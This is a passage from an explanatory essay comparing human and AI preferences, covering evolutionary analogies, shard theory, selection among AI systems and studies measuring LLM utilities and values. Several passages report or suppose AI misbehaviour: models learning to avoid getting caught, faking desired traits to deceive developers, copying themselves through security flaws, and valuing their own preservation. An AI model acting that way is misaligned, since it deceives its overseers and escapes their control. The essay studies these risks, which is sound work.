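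Heylighen recognises this problem under its usual name, reward hacking, and treats it as a reason not to force a model to maximise one measure. But developers already apply some pressure to maximise one measure when they train agents on automatically marked tasks.

His own account of evolution supports this. Reproductive success is a single criterion, yet it produced brains with many separate selectors, and those brains don't get stuck calculating their expected number of offspring. A single training target might likewise produce an agent with many learned tendencies that copes well with an open world. Such an agent would not be the pure maximiser of the paperclip story, so he may be right to doubt it. But the agent's tendencies might still differ from those its developers wanted.

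### Ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this mismatch central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their best-known examples come from food. Human ancestors who liked sugar, fat and salt got more energy and left more descendants. An outside observer who knew this might have guessed that modern humans would love bear fat with honey and salt. Instead, people invented ice cream, and they also drink sodas sweetened with sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Sweetness was a good sign of calories when the sweet foods available were fruit and honey, but many people kept pursuing the taste after they learned to make it without the calories.

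Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. During training, a model may acquire preferences that usually go along with being helpful. When it later has more options, it may find a way to satisfy those preferences better without helping anyone. They also think people can't predict what it would choose, just as the observer could not have predicted sucralose.

AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* explains why developers might not notice such a mismatch. They can read all the numbers in a trained model but understand little of what those numbers do. Training a model to act morally might produce one that values acting morally or one that avoids getting caught. The training target may also be faulty. Someone could write a whole page about what makes a good car, forget to mention noise, and end up with an unbearably loud car.

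The food examples show that a process can produce minds that don't want what it selected for. But human evolution is a single case, so we can't use it to predict how large the mismatch will be for AI. Most people who love ice cream also love their children, and loving one's children is much closer to what evolution favoured. Developers can also look for a particular mismatch and retrain the model, whereas evolution has no foresight. However, that helps only with mismatches that show up in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about those that appear once an AI is too powerful to correct.

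### The reply from shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) object to the analogy with evolution in *Shard Theory*, a series of forum posts. They argue that the closest human counterpart to training a network is learning within one brain. Evolution shaped the genes that gave Ana's brain some simple reward circuits, including one that responds to sugar on the tongue, and she then learned what to want.

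A toddler reaches for a cup that turns out to contain juice and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity led to the reaching, and after a few repetitions the sight of juice is enough to trigger that activity. As the child learns about fridges and shops, the same tendency can draw on more elaborate plans. Pope and colleagues call such a tendency a shard, meaning a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person's values consist of many shards, which may conflict. The child ends up wanting juice rather than the reward signal in its brain, which it knows nothing about.

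Alex Turner argues that genes can wire in a response to sugar because the taste receptors are in a predictable place, but that it would be much harder for them to wire in Ana's love for her sister or a fear of plane crashes. The brain forms its concepts of that sister and of planes through learning, so genes can't specify in advance where in the brain those concepts will be.

If this is right, it isn't surprising that Ana likes ice cream, because a circuit rewarded her for eating sweet things and she came to like them. There is a gap between liking ice cream and reproductive success because evolution could influence her desires only indirectly. AI developers can reward the behaviour they want as it happens, so they don't face that gap in the same form.

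Twin studies pose a difficulty for shard theory. They trace a good part of the differences in adult personality and attitudes to genetic differences, and much less to growing up in the same family. The theory could still be right, because genes could affect values by changing temperament or the strength of a reward circuit, and a study within one culture can't detect what that culture teaches everyone. But the theory needs to leave a larger role for inheritance than the phrase "mostly learned" suggests.

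Shard theory also gives developers only limited reassurance. Turner argues that reward strengthens an agent's tendencies without necessarily becoming the thing it wants, so an AI's goals may differ from what its developers rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but they and shard theorists disagree about what the differences will be like. Shard theorists expect a mixture of values that developers can partly predict from what they rewarded and when, and some of those values may be close to the intended ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue its unintended goals until there was no room left for people. Current evidence can't settle this, because nobody has trained a system with that much power over the world.

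### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition might favour systems nobody would have chosen, even if every training run went as intended. The race to delegate that Levine describes would also determine which AI systems spread, and Hendrycks expects it to favour those best at gaining influence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this work, defines a trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. An AI can have such a trait without a selfish motive. For example, an AI that helps engineers build a cleverer but less understandable successor would have one, because humans would lose some control.

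Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, they must pass on some of their traits, and those traits must affect how many copies each individual leaves. The conditions don't require genes, so software can satisfy them.

In a broad sense, AI systems in 2026 satisfy all three conditions. Companies offer many models in many versions, and people download open models and retrain them. A copy of a model inherits everything from the original, and new models reuse the code, data and sometimes the outputs of older ones. Popular models run on more machines and tend to have successors, while developers retire the others. In nearly all cases, though, humans decide what to copy.

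Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that the traits selection produces in AI depend on whether humans control it. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. A trait with a 5% reproductive advantage will spread whether the advantage comes from a prey animal's speed or a breeder's taste for floppy ears. But breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only when selection is blind. If developers withdraw models that deceive people or seek power, those traits will reduce a model's chances of having successors. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could select for lethality, much as some breeders selected dogs for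 fighting.

The two philosophers also doubt that AI development closely resembles evolution. Digital copying makes few errors, so new variants come mostly from engineers who have some idea of what their changes will do. Companies also borrow one another's ideas and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, so there is no clear line of descent. Yet a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research presents some of the same features as alarming, because AI systems that could pass on acquired traits and improve their own design wouldn't have to wait for lucky mutations. Deliberate design does make evolution faster, but its direction then depends on the designer, so it matters a lot whether humans or AIs do the designing.

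Dogs can't work out which traits a breeder wants and fake them, but a sufficiently capable AI might. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That defends their claim about natural selection, but much of the danger remains, because training might supply the selfishness and selection could then preserve whatever developers failed to detect. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out.

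*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two scenarios. Humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction in a "breeder" scenario, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises in open environments without human control. Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous. Even Heylighen warns that AI agents able to copy themselves with variation could compete with people for electricity. His reassurance about LLMs therefore depends on humans continuing to control the copying.

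Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), thinks such a scenario is further away than Müller and his co-authors suggest. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

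Self-copying alone would not make a feral population of AI systems evolve. If all the copies are identical, selection has no differences to act on, which is why most computer viruses spread without evolving. The population would also need heritable differences and a way to keep obtaining computing power after its owners tried to shut it down. The reports are evidence that AI systems can make unauthorised copies, and weaker evidence that a lasting population of them could survive. Rana and Singh (2026) propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators measure how evolvable a deployment is, covering both the model and the system around it.

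### Selection could erode human values too

Selection could also change the values of humans and their descendants. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers what might happen to music, humour, play and other things that people enjoy for their own sake. Some of these tastes may have evolved because they helped people attract mates or show off their abilities. If conditions changed, these pursuits could take up time without helping people survive or reproduce, however much people valued them.

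Bostrom imagines uploads, which are human minds running as software and able to copy themselves. An upload who spends every evening on music will earn less than one who works all the time, and can afford fewer copies. Eventually nearly all the uploads might be workers with no interest in music. In a bleaker scenario, uploads gradually replace parts of their own minds with more efficient modules from outside, until a thriving economy contains nobody conscious. In both scenarios, the successors began as humans and lost what they cared about through competition, not through defeat by an alien AI.

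He doesn't claim to know how likely these possibilities are. His proposed safeguard is a singleton, a single highest authority, such as a world government, that could prevent competition from determining which minds multiply. Müller and his co-authors recommend a more limited measure, central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The speed of copying matters a great deal. At 25 years per generation, the 95 generations in the earlier calculation would take almost 2,400 years, so human reproduction is unlikely to eliminate music soon. Software that produced a new generation every day would need about three months.

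## Are an AI's preferences stable enough to compare?

However an AI got its preferences, they must be fairly stable to be comparable with a person's. If the booking agent ranks a direct flight above a night bus in one conversation and below it in the next, it has no single ranking to compare with Ana's. Ana isn't perfectly consistent either, so it would be unfair to require the agent to be.

### Measuring preferences with forced choices

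The best-known attempt to measure an AI's preferences is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 LLMs two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B".

An LLM may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and it may also favour the option labelled "A" or "B" regardless of what that option says. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers therefore repeated most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each outcome half the time, which the method records as indifference.

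With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs that seemed close or that involved outcomes they had rarely tested, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. This model, which goes back to work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s, gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which measures how much that utility fluctuates. On each question, the LLM behaves as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and chose the higher one. The chance that it prefers *x* to *y* is

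*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the average utility of a direct flight is one unit above that of a bus, and each has a variance of 0.5. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is 1, so the LLM should choose the flight with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If each variance were 2 instead, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 69%, because the same gap would be harder to see through the noise.

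### Evidence for a single ranking

One test of consistency is to look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no utility function can fit. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest LLMs that Mazeika and colleagues tested did so in less than 1%. Utility functions fitted to the models' preferences also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

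The basic finding holds for more recent models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities follow decision theory. As models grew, the utility they gave to a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average over the individual candidates. Larger models also valued some situations as means to good results. That pattern disappeared when the researchers made the links between situations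 unrealistic, for example by saying that hard work made a promotion less likely.

Two further results suggest that the utilities do more than summarize a model's answers to test questions. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In larger models, a simple calculation on the network's internal activity predicted the utilities almost as well as the fitted model did. This is evidence that the network represents how desirable an outcome is, though it doesn't establish that this representation causes the choice.

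Mazeika and colleagues conclude that LLMs have value systems "in a meaningful sense", which is a stronger claim than a utility function's fit to an LLM's choices can support alone. Any set of choices without cycles fits some utility function, including choices an LLM made by imitating the typical answers of people online. It is more informative to test whether the LLM's ranking of options holds when circumstances change and whether it extends to new options.

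### Exchange rates between lives

The findings that attracted most attention concern how many of one thing a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve to the utility of *N* units of good *X*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *a* and *b* can differ from one good to another. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and the Japanese curve is higher by 2.3. One Japanese life then has the same utility as *N* American lives when ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* is about 10. The researchers report roughly that rate for GPT-4o. They also found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that it valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

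These rates are sensitive to small changes in utility because of the logarithm. If the gap between the two curves were 1.15 instead of 2.3, the rate would fall from about 10 to about 3. The question is also odd. The model has to pick which of two "observations about the state of the world" it prefers, and it might reason quite differently if it actually had to distribute medicine. The exchange rates are the most alarming part of the evidence, but also the part that most needs checking under other conditions.

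### Asking the same question within a different task

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the question. The utilities changed little, but none of these variations gave the model a different task.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason briefly before they answered, and they made over 1.2 million choices in total.

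In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a significant difference in 37% of cases. They also tested one model, Llama-3.3-70B, for other sources of variation. Rewording the question produced significant differences in 10% of cases, and changing the randomness of its output did so in 5%, about what chance would produce.

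The second experiment used 50 outcomes and a version of Mazeika's method. The broad ranking was very stable across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical orders. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Animal welfare, human lives and the AI's own preservation were among the least stable topics. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

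Trhlik and colleagues also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of the five contexts, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. For example, an outcome worth twice as much as another in one context might be worth nearly five times as much in a different context. The value of a human life relative to a fixed sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89.

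The figure of 2.47 compares the highest and lowest of five measurements, which random error alone would push apart. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times. The ratios also depend on a decision to give "no change" a utility of zero. The utility of an outcome close to zero can double, from 0.1 to 0.2, without much change in the model's preferences. These are also ratios of utilities, whereas Mazeika's exchange rates are ratios of quantities, so the result doesn't mean that the number of American lives per Japanese life shifted by 2.47 times. It is still good evidence that the strength of a model's preferences depends on its task.

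The model may also have been choosing what it predicted a Reddit user would write. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Ana would also argue differently in a school essay than in a message to her sister, without changing her mind. The most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest was the least sensitive. One would expect this if the effect comes partly from skill at adapting to a task.

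For a comparison with humans, though, the result matters more than the explanation. A researcher who asks the questions with no task attached has measured the model in one context among many, and that context was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit.

### Making an option better

A coherent ranking should also extend to options that nobody has asked about yet. Suppose the booking agent prefers a plain hotel room to a restaurant voucher, and a quieter, cleaner room to the plain one. It should then prefer the better room to the voucher. If it chooses the voucher instead, its preferences are circular.

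Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by changing one relevant property. After checking these "ladders" with another LLM, they kept 100. They had 16 model configurations choose between each step of each ladder and each of the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a ladder and statement if it chose each better step at least as often as any worse one.

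The average pass rate was 59.5%. The models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time. Yet a model could judge the fifth step better than the fourth but choose the fourth more often than the fifth when the alternative was an unrelated statement.

The pass rate is hard to interpret as a measure of coherence. The test is very strict in that a model fails if it chooses one step ten times out of 20 and the next step nine times, but lenient in that a model would pass if it ignored the improvements and always chose the other statement. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its curves were unusually flat, and it had the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend. Overall, the models clearly responded to the improvements, but not reliably at every step. Across all models, 77% of the curves had a significant upward trend, and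 for about 95% of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that coherence comes from scale. In the GPT-5.4 family with reasoning switched off, the pass rate was 25% for the smallest version, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%, so the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5-Hybrid from about 80% to 71%. The pass rates by topic should carry little weight, since the apparent weakness on religion is based on a single ladder.

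### One noisy ranking or several?

These inconsistencies could be noise around a single ranking, as Thurstone's model assumes, or an LLM could switch between several rankings. Three coherent rankings can produce an incoherent average. Suppose an LLM uses each of these rankings a third of the time: flight, train, bus; train, bus, flight; and bus, flight, train. It then prefers the flight to the train, the train to the bus, and the bus to the flight, each two-thirds of the time.

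*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers A to B in 70% of trials and B to C in 80%, the condition requires it to prefer A to C in at least 80%. Every combination of model and dataset in the study violated the condition significantly.

The paper assumes that any model with random noise around a single ranking, including Thurstone's, would satisfy this condition. That is true when the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika's version allows it to differ. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and that A has a variance of 8 while the others have variances of 0.5. The model then gives an 84% chance of preferring B to C but only a 75% chance of preferring A to C, which violates the condition even though there is only one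 ranking. The paper's result is therefore evidence against models with equal noise for every outcome, but it doesn't by itself refute Mazeika's.

It is also compatible with the accurate predictions from newer models. Many choices are between outcomes that are far apart, which almost any reasonable ranking will get right. Disagreements appear mainly among close or contested options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five LLMs judged violations of different moral principles, and a consistent ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of judgments. In one block of vignettes, changing the order of presentation reversed a ranking almost completely.

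### What models say and what they choose

A model's stated preferences might also differ from its revealed ones. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two in 24 models. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, mattered more, and revealed preferences by using 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which such values conflict. They then ranked 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

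The answer depended heavily on whether models could decline to choose. When the researchers forced a choice in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. When they allowed "equal preference" and "depends" in the questions about values, and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose for most models, including from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Models used the neutral answers in at least 48% of the comparisons, and some used them almost exclusively. But when the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking.

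Forced choices can therefore make a model look more decided than it is. Ana would probably also answer "it depends" if asked whether honesty or loyalty matters more, and she would be right to. When a model takes a side without being forced to, its stated preferences tend to match its forced choices better. Still, the "revealed" preferences in this study were answers to invented dilemmas, and how a booking agent spends Ana's money is a better test of what it will do.

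A related problem is whether a model can correctly report the reasons for its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had LLMs choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes (for drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and neither option was better on all four. They used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then predicted its choices in new cases.

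Suppose the estimated weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.3 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, drug B is one level better on safety, and they are equal on adherence. The total in favour of A is 1.5 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.8, which the method converts into a probability of choosing A of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Efficacy adds the most to A's total, so the method identifies it as the main reason for choosing A.

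Predictions of this kind matched 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the researchers' estimate only 61.0% of the time. In some mismatches, the two attributes were nearly equal in importance. The researchers also removed one attribute at a time in 314 mismatched cases. Removing the attribute they had estimated to be most important changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. So the models had fairly regular priorities in these simple problems, but their choices were a better guide to those priorities than their explanations were.

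### How consistent are people?

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group had the same choice, but described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a similar problem to test LLMs and treats this framing effect as well established in humans.

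People also reverse their preferences when the method of asking changes. Many people choose a very likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a comparable problem in LLMs, whose numerical judgments of what things are worth do not all fit one stable utility in dollars.

Human explanations can be unreliable too. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. An LLM that favours the option labelled "A" but explains its choice in terms of safety makes a similar mistake.

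AI research has little evidence on how people respond to rewording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a small survey in which 15 people rated how harmful some prompts were on a scale from 1 to 100. Across two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the average rating shifted by 17.7 points. Only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. The paper also reports that just 13% of participants changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average.

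On this evidence, people and LLMs seem to be inconsistent in similar ways. Both respond to wording and order, and both are more consistent about large differences than small ones. It is harder to say whether LLMs are more inconsistent, because none of the four 2026 studies that tested context, ladders, stated values and reasons gave people the same tasks. Nobody knows whether Ana would score above the 59.5% pass rate on Ajayi's ladders after answering thousands of questions about hotel rooms and geopolitics.

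Humans and LLMs may differ more deeply in what keeps their preferences consistent. Ana remembers what she chose yesterday and lives with the consequences. If someone showed her both versions of the disease problem, she could notice the conflict and settle on one answer. In the experiments, an LLM usually answers each question in a new conversation, so the results are closer to a poll of many copies than to an interview with one person. Role play with different characters also suggests that the same network can give answers that no single character would combine. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could correct itself as Ana could, but these studies don't test whether it would.

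### Comparing the strength of preferences

Even if both agents' preferences were stable, their utilities would be on separate, arbitrary scales. Suppose Ana assigns a utility of 1 to an early flight and 0 to a late one, while the booking agent assigns 0 to the early flight and 0.5 to the late one. The early flight has the higher total, 1 to 0.5. Multiplying the agent's utilities by ten gives the late flight the higher total, 5 to 1, without changing any choice the agent would make.

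The same is true of choices between gambles. If *u* is a utility function that describes an agent's choices, then so is

*v* = *ku* + *c*

for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. The change multiplies the expected utility of every gamble by *k* and adds *c*, so it leaves their order unchanged. No experiment that looks only at an agent's choices can reveal which *k* is the right one for comparing it with somebody else.

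Thurstone's model turns the frequency of choices into numbers, but the unit on its scale comes from the noise in those choices. Multiplying every average utility by ten and every variance by a hundred leaves all the probabilities in Mazeika's formula unchanged. Ana will choose the cheaper of two otherwise identical tickets every time, even if the difference is one cent and she hardly cares about it. Likewise, if the agent chooses the direct flight every time, its choices are consistent, but they don't show that the flight matters a great deal to it.

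Several useful comparisons don't depend on the scale. An exchange rate between quantities stays the same, because if ten of one thing and one of another have equal utility, they still do after any change to *k* or *c*. The ratios of utilities in the study by Trhlik and colleagues stay the same when every utility is multiplied by the same number, but they change when the zero point moves.

| Comparison between Ana and the booking agent | Does it survive a change of scale? | What it requires |
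|---|---|---|
| Which of two flights each ranks higher | Yes | Preferences that are stable in the relevant context |
| How many extra hours each would travel to save €100 | Yes | The same starting point, and a definite trade-off between time and money |
| Whether each cares more about avoiding a stopover than about avoiding an early start | Yes | Consistent choices between gambles, or an assumption about noise |
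| Whether the direct flight matters more to Ana than to the agent | No | A convention that links the two scales |
| Which flight gives the two of them the greatest total utility | No | A convention that links the two scales, and a reason to give their utilities equal weight |

One possible convention gives each party's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Comparisons then depend on which outcomes are listed. If the list contains only an aisle seat and a middle seat, the difference between them is 1 for both Ana and the agent. If the list also includes missing the wedding, which Ana thinks is a hundred times worse than a middle seat, her difference between the seats shrinks to about 0.01. If the agent considers missing the wedding just as bad as a middle seat, its difference stays at 1. The convention then implies that the choice of seat matters about a hundred times more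 to the agent than to Ana, although neither has changed its preferences.

Another convention is to measure both agents' utilities in money. Ana might pay €80 to avoid a stopover, and the agent might spend €40 of its budget to avoid one. But €80 means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and money may mean nothing to a program that can't spend it on anything else.

The same formal problem exists between two people. Economists have argued about it since at least the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins denied that observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. People still make such comparisons in everyday life, and they have some basis for them. Ana can guess how much a cancelled wedding would upset her sister because they have similar bodies and nervous systems, and similar things have upset them before. The booking agent may write that a cancellation would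 be devastating, but it learned that word from people, and we can't tell from its choices or vocabulary whether its scale has anything in common with Ana's.

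## How alike are human and AI values on the same tests?

Researchers can give people and models the same test and check whether they rank things alike, though they can't yet tell whether a direct flight matters as much to the booking agent as it does to Ana.

### Survey answers

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, politics, money and social life, and its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Schwartz's theory of basic values sorts what people care about into ten values: power, achievement, hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (concern for people close to you), tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite ones to conflict.

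Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the theory in *Do LLMs Have Values?* to compare about 95,000 respondents from that wave with 106 LLMs. They asked each model 242 of the survey's questions in each of 625 invented situations, or about 150,000 questions per model. The situations varied in economic pressure, social norms, danger to the community and position in a hierarchy.

To score the answers, they converted each one to a number from 0 to 1. For example, a person who says that friends are "very important" gets 1, and one who says "rather important" gets 0.66. A person's score on a value is the average over all the questions linked to it, so ten numbers describe each person. The distance between a model and the average person is then

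*d* = √( (*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₁₀ − *h*₁₀)² )

where *m* stands for the model's scores and *h* for the human averages. A model that scored 0.3 higher than the average person on two values and the same on the other eight would be at a distance of about 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues report an average human-to-human distance of 0.527. The 12 closed models in their main results, which are available only through their developers, averaged 0.984 from the human mean, and the ten open models averaged 0.752. Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly close at 0.608, GPT-5 was at 0.974, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest away at 1.505. One small open model, Hunyuan 7B, was only 0.410 from the mean. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a narrow, idealised core of values and lack human diversity.

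The size of these distances is doubtful. To reach 1.505, Gemini would have to differ from the average person by about 0.48 on each of the ten values, nearly half of each scale. Zhang and colleagues also print different scoring formulas for the two groups. The formula for people averages answers, while the one for models adds some answers and subtracts others, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

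Another problem is that five LLMs linked the questions to values by majority vote, and four of the five are also among the models in the main results. All five linked the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Many people would have expected benevolence, since Schwartz defines it as concern for the people one is close to. If these links are wrong, a model that rates friends as important can get a misleadingly high score for stimulation.

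Even a perfectly scored survey would show only how a model answers when asked. LLMs are trained on a great deal of writing about values, probably including reports of this survey, and a model can write that family is very important even though it has no family. People also give answers that make them look good, but they usually have lives outside the survey that their answers are supposed to describe.

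### Matching an average and matching a range

Suppose ten nurses on Ana's ward rate the importance of tradition. Five give it 0.1 and five give it 0.9, so the average is 0.5. A model that always answers 0.5 matches the average but agrees with none of the nurses, while a model that always answers 0.9 is well above the average but agrees with half of them. A third model that answers 0.1 in half of its conversations and 0.9 in the rest would match the distribution, meaning the share of people who give each answer, even though no nurse switches between the two answers.

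Zhang and colleagues use a measure that takes both the average and the spread into account, called the 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single value with bell-shaped scores, it is

*W*² = (*μ*ₘ − *μ*ₕ)² + (*σ*ₘ − *σ*ₕ)²

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and the small letters stand for model and humans. Suppose a country has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.05 is at a distance of 0.15. A model with the same spread as the country but an average of 0.8 is at a distance of 0.3.

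Across all ten values, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. About 92% of the squared distance between models and people came from differences in their average answers, rather than in how varied the answers were. Of 21 models that Zhang and colleagues examined for spread, 11 gave less varied answers than the least varied national group.

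The spreads are also not directly comparable, because one comes from a single model answering in many situations and the other from many people who each took the survey once. If Ana answered the same 242 questions in 625 situations, her answers would almost certainly vary less than a whole country's. A model with a narrow spread could therefore still resemble a person, although it would be a poor substitute for a population.

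The resemblance between different companies' models is better evidence of uniformity. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five groups with similar values. Nine of the 12 closed models were closest to the same group, which contains only 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Stimulation was the highest value for all nine models, but power wasn't in the top three for any of them, so they only partly resemble this group. Nine of the ten open models were closest to other groups. The groups are also a little hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe the largest as high in stimulation and self-direction, but their table lists its top values as power, universalism and conformity.

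Training seems to contribute to the uniformity. When Zhang and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, the trained versions gave answers that varied less. However, their values shifted in different directions depending on the model family, and not always towards the human average.

How much the range matters depends on what people use the model for. A political scientist who wants to replace survey respondents with LLMs needs the whole distribution of opinions, including unpopular ones, while Ana needs an agent that understands one person. But if millions of people took advice from a few models with similar leanings, that advice might be less varied than what they would have given one another.

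### A game in which players choose their own goals

Most tests give people and models a goal and measure how well they pursue it. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let participants choose their own goals. They compared five models with 175 people from an earlier experiment in which they played apprentices learning to brew potions.

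In each round, the player picked one of six potions and then chose ingredients. The flask filled only if the ingredients were right and in the right order. Some potions needed two of four ingredients, which allows 12 possible recipes. Others needed all four, which allows 24. Some recipes shared a hidden structure, so learning one could help with another. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, players had 144 rounds in which they could choose freely. They then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes they could work out from the others. They earned nothing extra for learning more recipes.

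The models played a text version 50 times each, with a record of all their earlier rounds. One of them, Centaur, is an LLM that researchers trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The table gives averages.

| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes in the free rounds | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
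| Chose the same potion as in the previous round | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of goals (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Correct on the surprise test, known potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
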